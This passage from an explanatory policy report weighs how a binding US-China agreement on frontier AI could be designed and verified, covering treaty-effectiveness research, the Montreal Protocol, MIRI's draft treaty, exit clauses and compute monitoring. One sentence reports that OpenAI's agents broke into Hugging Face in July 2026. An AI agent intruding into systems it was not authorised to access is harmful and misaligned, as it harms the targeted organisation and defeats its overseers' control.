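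The Senate does sometimes approve arms control treaties, as it did in 2010 when it voted 71 to 26 for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Presidents can also make many international agreements without the Senate, but their successors can easily abandon them. A president can sometimes withdraw from a treaty without a Senate vote too, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Other governments might reasonably conclude that American commitments are hard to secure and that a later president could abandon them fairly easily.

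Domestic politics can also speed up a deal. Fearon writes that negotiators in the 1960s made the concessions that completed a round of trade talks only when the American side's authority from Congress was about to expire.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that these obstacles make binding coordination close to impossible under present conditions, and that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis. A disaster could lead governments to change their beliefs about the danger at the same time, and it could weaken the people who normally block action. The table lists four of their cases.

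| Crisis | Main result | Binding on states? |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | Two conventions within five months, on early warning and emergency help | Yes, for those that joined |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital | Not as international rules, though countries put Basel III into national law |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | Stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms | No |
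| COVID-19 pandemic | A pandemic agreement with important guidance missing or non-binding | Only in part |

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises are most effective at getting states to accept common limits when the cause is clear, all major powers suffer alike, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to act. The financial crisis met these conditions. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people even by official counts, but governments argued over its origin and competed for vaccines.

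The cases support a weaker claim than the one about binding rules. Only Chernobyl quickly produced new treaties, and those dealt with warning and assistance. States didn't adopt a general treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. A crisis isn't always necessary either, since states banned blinding laser weapons in 1995 without one. The argument is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that a crisis that produced no treaty didn't meet one of the listed conditions.

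The events of 2026 are a modest test of whether a crisis can lead states to accept common limits. Governments moved faster after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but nothing they agreed limits what developers may build. A much larger disaster might achieve more, but if it were an irreversible loss of control, regulation would come too late.

Crises can also produce bad rules. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that poorer countries had little say in the financial reforms after 2008, even though the crisis had hurt them. Governments acting in a hurry may write rules that address only the last accident, or give themselves emergency powers that they later keep.

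The greater danger is perhaps that an AI incident makes states race harder. If an AI system shuts down a power grid by accident, leaders may conclude that the technology is too dangerous to rush. But if they believe a rival did it deliberately, they may conclude that AI wins wars, which makes winning the race more valuable and pushes them back towards the prisoner's dilemma. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 led to both restraint and racing. Within a year the superpowers had a hotline and a partial test ban, but the Soviet Union then spent the rest of the decade building up its missile forces. In September, Krasodomski (2026) similarly urged governments, in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, to take Anthropic's alarm seriously without using it as a pretext for more rivalry with Beijing.

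Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best and want governments to draft agreements now, so that negotiators don't have to start from nothing after a disaster. They cite the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. A full draft of the amendment existed years before governments were ready to adopt it. A draft would save time and is worth having even if no crisis comes. But it would not settle who has to accept the less favourable terms, and a frightened government may be even less willing to accept them if it blames the other side for the disaster.

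## How could a binding agreement on frontier AI be designed?

Even if the United States and China decided to limit frontier AI, they would still have to settle whom the agreement would bind, what it would prohibit and how it would treat states that stayed out. Researchers have measured how well many earlier treaties worked, and most of their results are discouraging.

### Which treaties have worked?

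In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of whether treaties achieve their aims. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 of these gave enough detail to be combined statistically, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties, a team member told the science magazine Nautilus.

Two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results. Countries that joined it tended to have worse human rights practices and more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments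 may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

The team also compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's bodies, showed promise for making treaties more effective. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, perhaps because each extra government in a consensus negotiation weakens the text a little.

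The review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. The effect of a treaty meant to prevent a rare disaster is also hard to measure. And governments may add enforcement mainly when they already want a treaty to work, in which case the effect attributed to enforcement would come from their determination. Still, the AI declarations of 2026 rely on openness and discussion, and the review gives little reason to expect much from these measures alone.

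### Compliance and depth

Many international lawyers are more optimistic, because states seem to keep most of their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to comply. Officials can't keep recalculating the national interest, so they follow the rules already in place, and governments usually shape a treaty to suit their interests before they sign it. On this view, which political scientists call the managerial school, a state that breaks a treaty has often misread a vague text, lacked the money or staff to carry it out, or needed more time, so clearer rules, practical help and openness do more good than sanctions, which are expensive and hard to organise.

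*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that a good compliance record may only show that states choose easy treaties. The important measure is a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway.

Their example is a treaty between two countries that would otherwise each impose 100% tariffs on the other. If a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation, the treaty can sustain a tariff cut of 5%. Even permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as cuts deepen. Real environmental agreements fit this pattern fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in one set of them.

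The managerial school is still right that punishing a government achieves little if it lacks the staff to comply. Chayes and Chayes also doubt that anyone can measure the general level of compliance, and they think it equally impossible to prove that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests. They accept that a treaty can fail even when states comply with it. Members of the whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Similarly, AI developers would all comply with a cap on training compute set above what they planned to use, but the cap wouldn't limit their plans.

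For AI, the managerial approach seems well suited to incident reports, or to helping countries that lack people to test models. A limit that made OpenAI or DeepSeek abandon the best model it had planned would require a much bigger change in behavior and would probably need enforcement.

### Why states stay out

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that last only if each member prefers staying to leaving.

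Suppose a state that takes a precaution loses 3.5, and each of the ten states, including that one, gains 1. If every state acts, each gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. But a state acting alone loses 3.5 and gains only 1, so without an agreement nobody acts.

Some of the states could form a treaty and act together only when that benefits the members. Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they wouldn't act. Four would each get 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop acting and the leaver would get nothing, so it stays. With five members, each gets 1.5, but a state that leaves gets 4, because the remaining four still act. Only a coalition of four is therefore stable. The six outsiders get 4 each, eight times as much as each member, and the ten states together get 26, compared with 65 if all acted.

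The states could try writing a treaty that lapses unless all ten belong. A state that left would then lose its 6.5, so in theory none would leave. But if one did, the other nine would each get 5.5 by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would probably agree to continue, and the tenth state knows this. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that states can and often do renegotiate, which makes a threat to abandon the treaty hard to believe.

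A penalty on outsiders works better. A state that leaves the full treaty saves 3.5 and loses 1, so it gains 2.5. If the members can impose a penalty of at least 2.5 on any state outside, all ten stay. But the penalty may depend on the number of members. If each member's trade restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.5, five members impose a penalty of exactly 2.5, and a state gains by joining only when more than five others already belong. A minimum participation clause helps here because it lets states ratify without being bound by a treaty too small to put enough pressure on outsiders.

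Members also have to be willing to impose the penalty, which usually hurts them too. In a model of climate agreements by Eichner and Pethig (2015), threatening an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases the threat would have kept every country in the agreement, but it wasn't credible. Payments between members sometimes made it credible.

Barrett concludes that a treaty should deter states from leaving before it tries to deter smaller breaches. A member can usually escape its duties by leaving, so fines for breaking a treaty deter little if leaving is free. A penalty big enough to keep states in is also big enough to deter smaller breaches. Barrett thought the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases were wrong to haggle over targets before asking what they could enforce. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and Canada later left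 it.

### How the Montreal Protocol kept states in

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It combined three of the tools from the ten-state example.

The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid much of their compliance costs. Every UN member has since joined, and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

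Other governments believed the trade threat because the members would benefit from carrying it out. If CFC factories had moved to countries outside the treaty, which Barrett calls leakage, the members' cuts would have achieved nothing. When Russia later threatened not to comply, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade, and that was enough to make it comply. Barrett thinks sanctions are acceptable against free riders but not against countries with little interest in the problem. The fund made the pressure fairer, because a poor country has less of a grievance when others cover its costs.

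The protocol is also easy to tighten. Members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The change binds every member without another ratification. In 1990 members used this procedure to turn a planned halving of CFCs into a complete phase-out. Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which each state must ratify.

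An AI treaty could copy much of this. If members limited training, developers might move their staff and data centres to non-members, so members would have good reason to deny those countries advanced chips. Like CFCs, these chips are physical goods that few companies can make. Models are much harder to control this way because anyone with a copy of the weights can send it across a border in minutes.

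The larger differences between CFCs and frontier AI are in what states would give up and what an outsider could do. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and states did not expect CFCs to give them a military advantage. Ozone damage builds up with each tonne, so a treaty that covers nine-tenths of production prevents about nine-tenths of the harm. If a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that covered nine-tenths of frontier AI might prevent much less than nine-tenths of the harm. An AI treaty would therefore need wider participation and stronger pressure on outsiders, even though states would have more to lose by joining.

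### A framework convention with stronger duties

A framework convention is the easiest of the AI proposals to start, because governments can join before they agree on the details. Villalobos and Maas think it could also prevent the United States and its allies from following one set of rules while countries closer to China follow another. Events in 2026, after they wrote, support their concern. China founded an AI organisation in Shanghai, and France gathered mostly American allies around the Paris Call.

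The main danger of a framework convention is delay. The Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after its parent convention, but the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, which is longer than GPT models have existed, and the Paris Agreement took effect 22 years after it. Governments have often chosen framework conventions because they couldn't agree on anything firmer, and the same disagreements make the protocols hard to negotiate. Some governments will also treat the convention's minimum duties as all they need to do.

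Villalobos and Maas propose several remedies. The convention could list the protocols that states must negotiate and set deadlines for them. Its regular conference could develop basic compliance checks without waiting for a protocol. Members could reserve access to their markets, or to some of AI's benefits, for countries that meet the standards. The convention could also ban some things from the start, such as highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead or that people could very easily misuse.

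These suggestions would help, but a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige states to agree, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's decades-old promise of disarmament talks has shown. The proposed ban has also become harder to accept since 2024, because companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Negotiators would need to define the ban much more narrowly.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

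In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify whole countries. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

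Aviation works in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency audits national regulators rather than individual airlines, and the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding American routes if it thinks their regulator is too weak. Governments may accept audits of their regulators more readily than foreign inspections of their companies, because their own officials stay in charge.

The penalty would be quite convincing against a small country that wanted to host a lightly regulated developer, but much less so against the United States or China, since few countries could afford to stop trading with either. Tracing AI through supply chains would also be difficult. Barrett considered it virtually impossible to work out the greenhouse gas emissions behind every traded product, and AI may soon play some part in making nearly everything. A ban on chip exports would be simpler to apply.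 The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so two governments that feared each other's military programmes would need a separate agreement.

### An agency for AI

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" want a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could set standards, send inspectors and tell governments when a developer broke the rules. The IAEA opened in 1957, but most states had no general duty to accept its inspections until the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. An AI agency would likewise have little to enforce until states agreed on limits, although it could train inspectors and develop tests in the meantime.

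Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more ambitious version in 2023, in which a multinational consortium would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI systems. Its members would ban all other work on them. This would end the race between companies, and the consortium could spend as long on safety as its members wanted. It would also require governments to hand their most valuable technology to an institution they didn't control. The United States proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union refused.

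### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the risk of AI causing human extinction, has drafted the articles of a treaty. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban superintelligence, and work that brings it materially closer, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The table lists the treaty's main limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as best guesses.

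| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ | Banned |
| Permitted training that takes more than 10²² | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training with less than 10²² | Free |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) | Only in monitored facilities |
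| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned |

The limits are strict. The main ban starts at 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so no company could train a new model on that scale. The rule on clusters supports the rule on training, because sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second and would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴.

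The ban on research is the most unusual part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ calculations to train today could be matched in three years with 10²⁴, which would fit under the limit. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues prefer to restrict research, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

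The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit other powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last perhaps six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would therefore try to bring in nearly every other state. It would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

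Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for this. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as concern grows. Arms control has usually developed this way, but the approach is hard to reconcile with their warning that governments have to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, governments must control how people run it as well as limit training. OpenAI put its Astra model in its own highest category of cyber risk in September 2026, so an agreement that restricted only new training might already be too late for that danger.

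### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who must join | What it bans or licenses | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | As many states as possible; the United States and China for any limit on frontier AI | A few bans at the start, with the rest left to protocols | New protocols, which each state must ratify |
| Certification of countries | Enough large markets and chip exporters to make exclusion hurt | National governments license developers to a common standard | The organisation revises its standards |
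| Inspection agency | States with frontier developers | Nothing, unless a treaty gives it limits to enforce | The agency updates its tests, but states set the limits |
| Single global project | Every state able to build frontier AI | All advanced development outside the project | The project's members decide |
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | Training above 10²⁴ calculations and some research; smaller runs need approval | A technical body and the Executive Council adjust the limits |

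Governments could combine several of these designs. For instance, a convention could set up an agency that certifies countries. Hoffman and colleagues' finding about smaller forums favours starting with a short, precise agreement between the United States and China and opening it to other states soon afterwards. So does the fact that a limit without these two leading powers would miss most frontier developers. However, the other states would be joining rules they had no part in writing, which has already discouraged some countries from joining the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention.

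Different rules should be updated in different ways. Testing methods may need revising every few months, and technical staff could do that. A limit on training affects national power, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let a majority of other states change it. They might accept a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's double majority if each kept a veto over loosening the limit but not over tightening it briefly in an emergency, though even that would be a large concession.

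### Terms for joining and leaving

An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States, China and states with, say, nine-tenths of the world's AI chips before it takes effect. That would protect early joiners from being bound before their rivals, but any state whose ratification is required could block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states. Thirty years later it still isn't in force, because several of those states, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

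The conditions for leaving have received less attention. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. These terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied state can leave. None specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. The table gives five examples.

| Treaty | Planned length | Notice needed to leave | What happened |
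|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which many states don't recognise |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
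| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three years | The United States left, rejoined and left again |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text says three.)

An AI agreement needs a plan for how it will end because its supporters mostly want a delay, not a permanent ban. Finke considers a cap on training compute that governments would raise in steps, and asks what should trigger each step. A fixed date is clear and familiar, but reaching it wouldn't mean AI had become safe, and developers would spend the last year getting ready to race. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its verdict. A period without AI incidents would be weak evidence, because systems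 that are safe under a cap may not stay safe without one. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage an incident.

Scher and colleagues suggest strict conditions for lifting their limits, including a record of solving problems over several years in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finke prefers to start with a limit and settle the conditions later. Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

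More governments might sign Finke's plan, since it would commit them for only five years. But a government that wanted to end the limits might be able to do so just by refusing every proposal until the five years ran out. Members could prevent this by keeping the limits in place unless a large majority voted to lift them, but fewer states would then join.

Finke would also let a member leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. A member that saw an outsider start building could therefore be free to respond by the time the outsider finished. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. It also means any member could turn the arrangement back into a race within four months.

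Finke wouldn't include this clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. Under the general law of treaties, a state usually can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal provision, unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. Governments know this, and it's hard to imagine the US Senate approving a limit on American AI that the US couldn't withdraw from. A longer notice period, perhaps a year, might be a better compromise if the members could see new data centres early enough.

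### Objections to strict limits

Treaties are slow to amend, so a badly chosen limit could last for decades, and some companies would gain from keeping it. Under MIRI's draft, a company that already had a model above the limit could keep selling it, while nobody could train a competing model. Expiry dates and adjustable thresholds reduce this danger, but they also make it easier for companies to lobby for weaker limits. Negotiators can't avoid both problems, so their choice depends on whether they think a halt that lasts too long is worse than one that ends too soon.

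Enforcing the limits would also concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, governments would track chips, approve training and interview researchers, and two governments would lead in running the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse this power. They reply that without an agreement, a private company will probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and shared control as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and the only alternative is an uncontrolled race, but it is weaker against proposals for licensing or certification, which would put some checks on companies without policing research.

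The lost benefits could be large, since more capable models might speed up medical research or make poor countries richer. People could keep using existing models under MIRI's draft, but Scher and colleagues concede that the world would miss out on some valuable models. They think even a 10% chance of human extinction is enough to justify this loss. Somebody who put the chance at one in a thousand and expected the next few models to help cure serious diseases could reasonably disagree.

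Some researchers expect AI systems to do much of the work on alignment, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that by the time systems are capable enough, they may be too dangerous to trust. This is a good reason not to promise an early end to the limits, but it doesn't show that they must last for decades.

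The hardest objection concerns states that haven't joined the agreement. A treaty can't create duties for them, and the UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Members may generally refuse to sell their chips, although a ban aimed at non-members could conflict with world trade rules. Sabotaging a foreign data centre would be far harder to justify, and could start the kind of war the agreement is partly meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no country has a purely private right to build it. Even a government that accepted this might doubt that the United States and China should decide when the danger was real.

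Members could reduce the need for force by making membership more attractive. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, partly because it promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could offer members cheap access to approved models and computing power, and help with testing. A country with no frontier developer might find that offer worthwhile, but France or Israel, which could hope to build their own frontier systems, would want much more.

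## Could compliance be verified and enforced?

Neither the United States nor China would keep to a limit on frontier AI for long without some way to check on the other. Governments could check four things: AI chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs that produce models, and how people use the finished models. Most proposals start with hardware because it is the easiest to find and count.

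*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compliance could be verified and enforced: training needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can detect; governments can withhold chips; and calculations can be counted, which gives at least a rough measure of capability. It also helps that the chip supply chain depends on a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

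An agreement has a much better chance of stopping a model during training than of controlling it afterwards. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rival that no copy survived. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants development halted, but people who oppose a halt could accept this point.

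### What each method shows and exposes

| Method | What it can show | Secrets it may expose | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and roughly where it is | Customers and military purchases | Companies keep sales records, but there is no international registry |
| Inspection of declared data centres | How many chips a site has and whether they are running | Site security, and commercial or military work | The techniques do, but no treaty provides for them |
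| On-chip monitoring | How many calculations a chip has done, and perhaps what kind | Training methods, unless the design conceals them | Only basic counters |
| Network monitoring | Whether declared work accounts for a data centre's traffic | Little, if inspectors keep only coded fingerprints | As a research proposal |
| Electricity records | Sites with large, steady power use | Other industrial activity | Yes, where utilities cooperate |
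| Satellite images | Large data centres, including ones under construction | Little that is not already visible from above | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden projects and their purpose | Anything the person knows | Some national protections, but no international channel |

The United States may soon require part of a registry for a different purpose, to stop chips being smuggled to China. The proposed Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced chips verify where the chips end up. They could use inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). TechSpot reports that the signal method times messages between a chip and a server, which is enough to identify the country the chip is in. The industry's trade association called the requirements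 "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements.

In mid-November Congress was still deciding whether to include the bill in its annual defence legislation. Even if it passes, it will only help the US government find exported chips. China would also want to know how many chips are in the United States, and the United States would want to count the chips Chinese companies make at home.

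Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre without new technology, provided they can arrive without much warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for allowing only "periodic" audits. Military sites are harder to verify. Barnett points out that a state may refuse to open them, and that even a state with no AI chips there would have to convince its rivals that it has none.

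On-chip monitoring could let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own calculations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against a hostile operator. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop better meters, which would then take another four years to become widespread. Software that reads power and network data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where operators were cooperating. Ansari concludes that the methods treaties need most are the least mature.

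*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would record a fingerprint of all the traffic, meaning a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The operator would later have to show that the work it declared matches the fingerprint.

Satellite monitoring requires no one's permission and, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, reliably finds data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Electricity records can also point to large sites, but they can't distinguish AI training from other uses such as climate simulation.

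People may be the best source of information about a secret programme. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit them for a hidden project unnoticed. Laws such as California's SB 53 protect employees who report catastrophic risks at companies, but a researcher who told foreign inspectors about a government's breach could still be prosecuted for revealing state secrets.

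The openness that verification requires can deter governments from an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Much of the unfinished engineering aims to let a state show a rival that it has kept one rule without revealing anything else. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, suggests that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

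### Where verification would fail first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under a control regime. They divide the work into three parts:

- *Preventing uncontrolled acquisition* means tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.
- *Detecting hidden capacity* means finding existing chips outside the regime.
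- *Preventing escape* means making sure that monitored data centres do no prohibited work.

They sorted the policies in eight proposed agreements into these categories and found that most of the attention went to preventing escape. They then looked for each policy's *enforcement breaking point*, the compute threshold at which it stops working. As the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls, smaller facilities can break the agreement.

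Preventing escape should remain possible at low thresholds, because inspectors who no longer trust their instruments can have the whole site switched off. Preventing acquisition should also remain possible while so few factories can make the chips, since governments could halt production in the worst case. Detecting hidden capacity fails first, because small data centres, unlike large ones, look like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

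The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to small firms with nothing to hide, but a government can't assume that a rival's untraced chips do.

Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis of public data. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the analysis can't rule out much larger hidden sites if a state deliberately conceals them. It also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which may be harder than the engineering. Still, it gives a good reason to start tracking new chips from the factory before any treaty exists, so that inspectors won't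 have to find them later.

### A limit that has to keep falling

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ calculations to train, and states ban training runs of that size. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the limit must drop to 10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ calculations after three years to keep blocking that ability.

The best current estimate is a good deal faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho estimates a fall of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a higher figure, based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute.

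| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | Limit after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of both ranges | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | The example above | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | High end of the safety report's range | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 10²³ |
| 60-fold | MIRI's estimate | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

These figures are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found falls of 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10, and called its own method "quite unreliable". The trend also might not continue under a treaty. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the gain may come from methods that help mainly in larger training runs. If so, a treaty that stopped runs from growing would also slow the fall. But that study extrapolated from small experiments, and Ho thinks much of the progress comes from better training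 data, which developers could keep improving under a cap on compute.

At the tenfold rate, inspectors would soon struggle to detect training sites. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would take nearly four months to perform 10²⁶ calculations. A year later, 1,000 of them could produce an equally capable model in the same time, and after two years 100 could. Satellites would probably find the 10,000-chip site but miss the two smaller ones. Barnett writes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model.

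MIRI's draft treaty restricts research partly for this reason, but research is harder to check than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that inspectors could review monitored training runs for prohibited new methods. Such reviews would not reveal methods that a state both developed and used in secret data centres.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan describes a second problem, which would arise even if training methods stopped improving. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both pause but keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months. The later in the pause the follower starts a secret programme, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to catch up. The leader has only that time to notice and respond. Catching up would take 12 months if the programme started at the beginning of the pause,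 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

Gan then asks when both countries would still accept the pause. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to it, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1 if both race. If inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they catch a secret programme within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that is caught ends up in a race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

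2.5 ≥ 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*).

This requires *mw* to be at least 0.383, which corresponds to a 32% chance of being caught in time. But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. So *m* can be at most 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056, and *w* must be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops to that level 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than either country will spend.

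| Assumption changed | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| The leader needs two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | The pause never starts |

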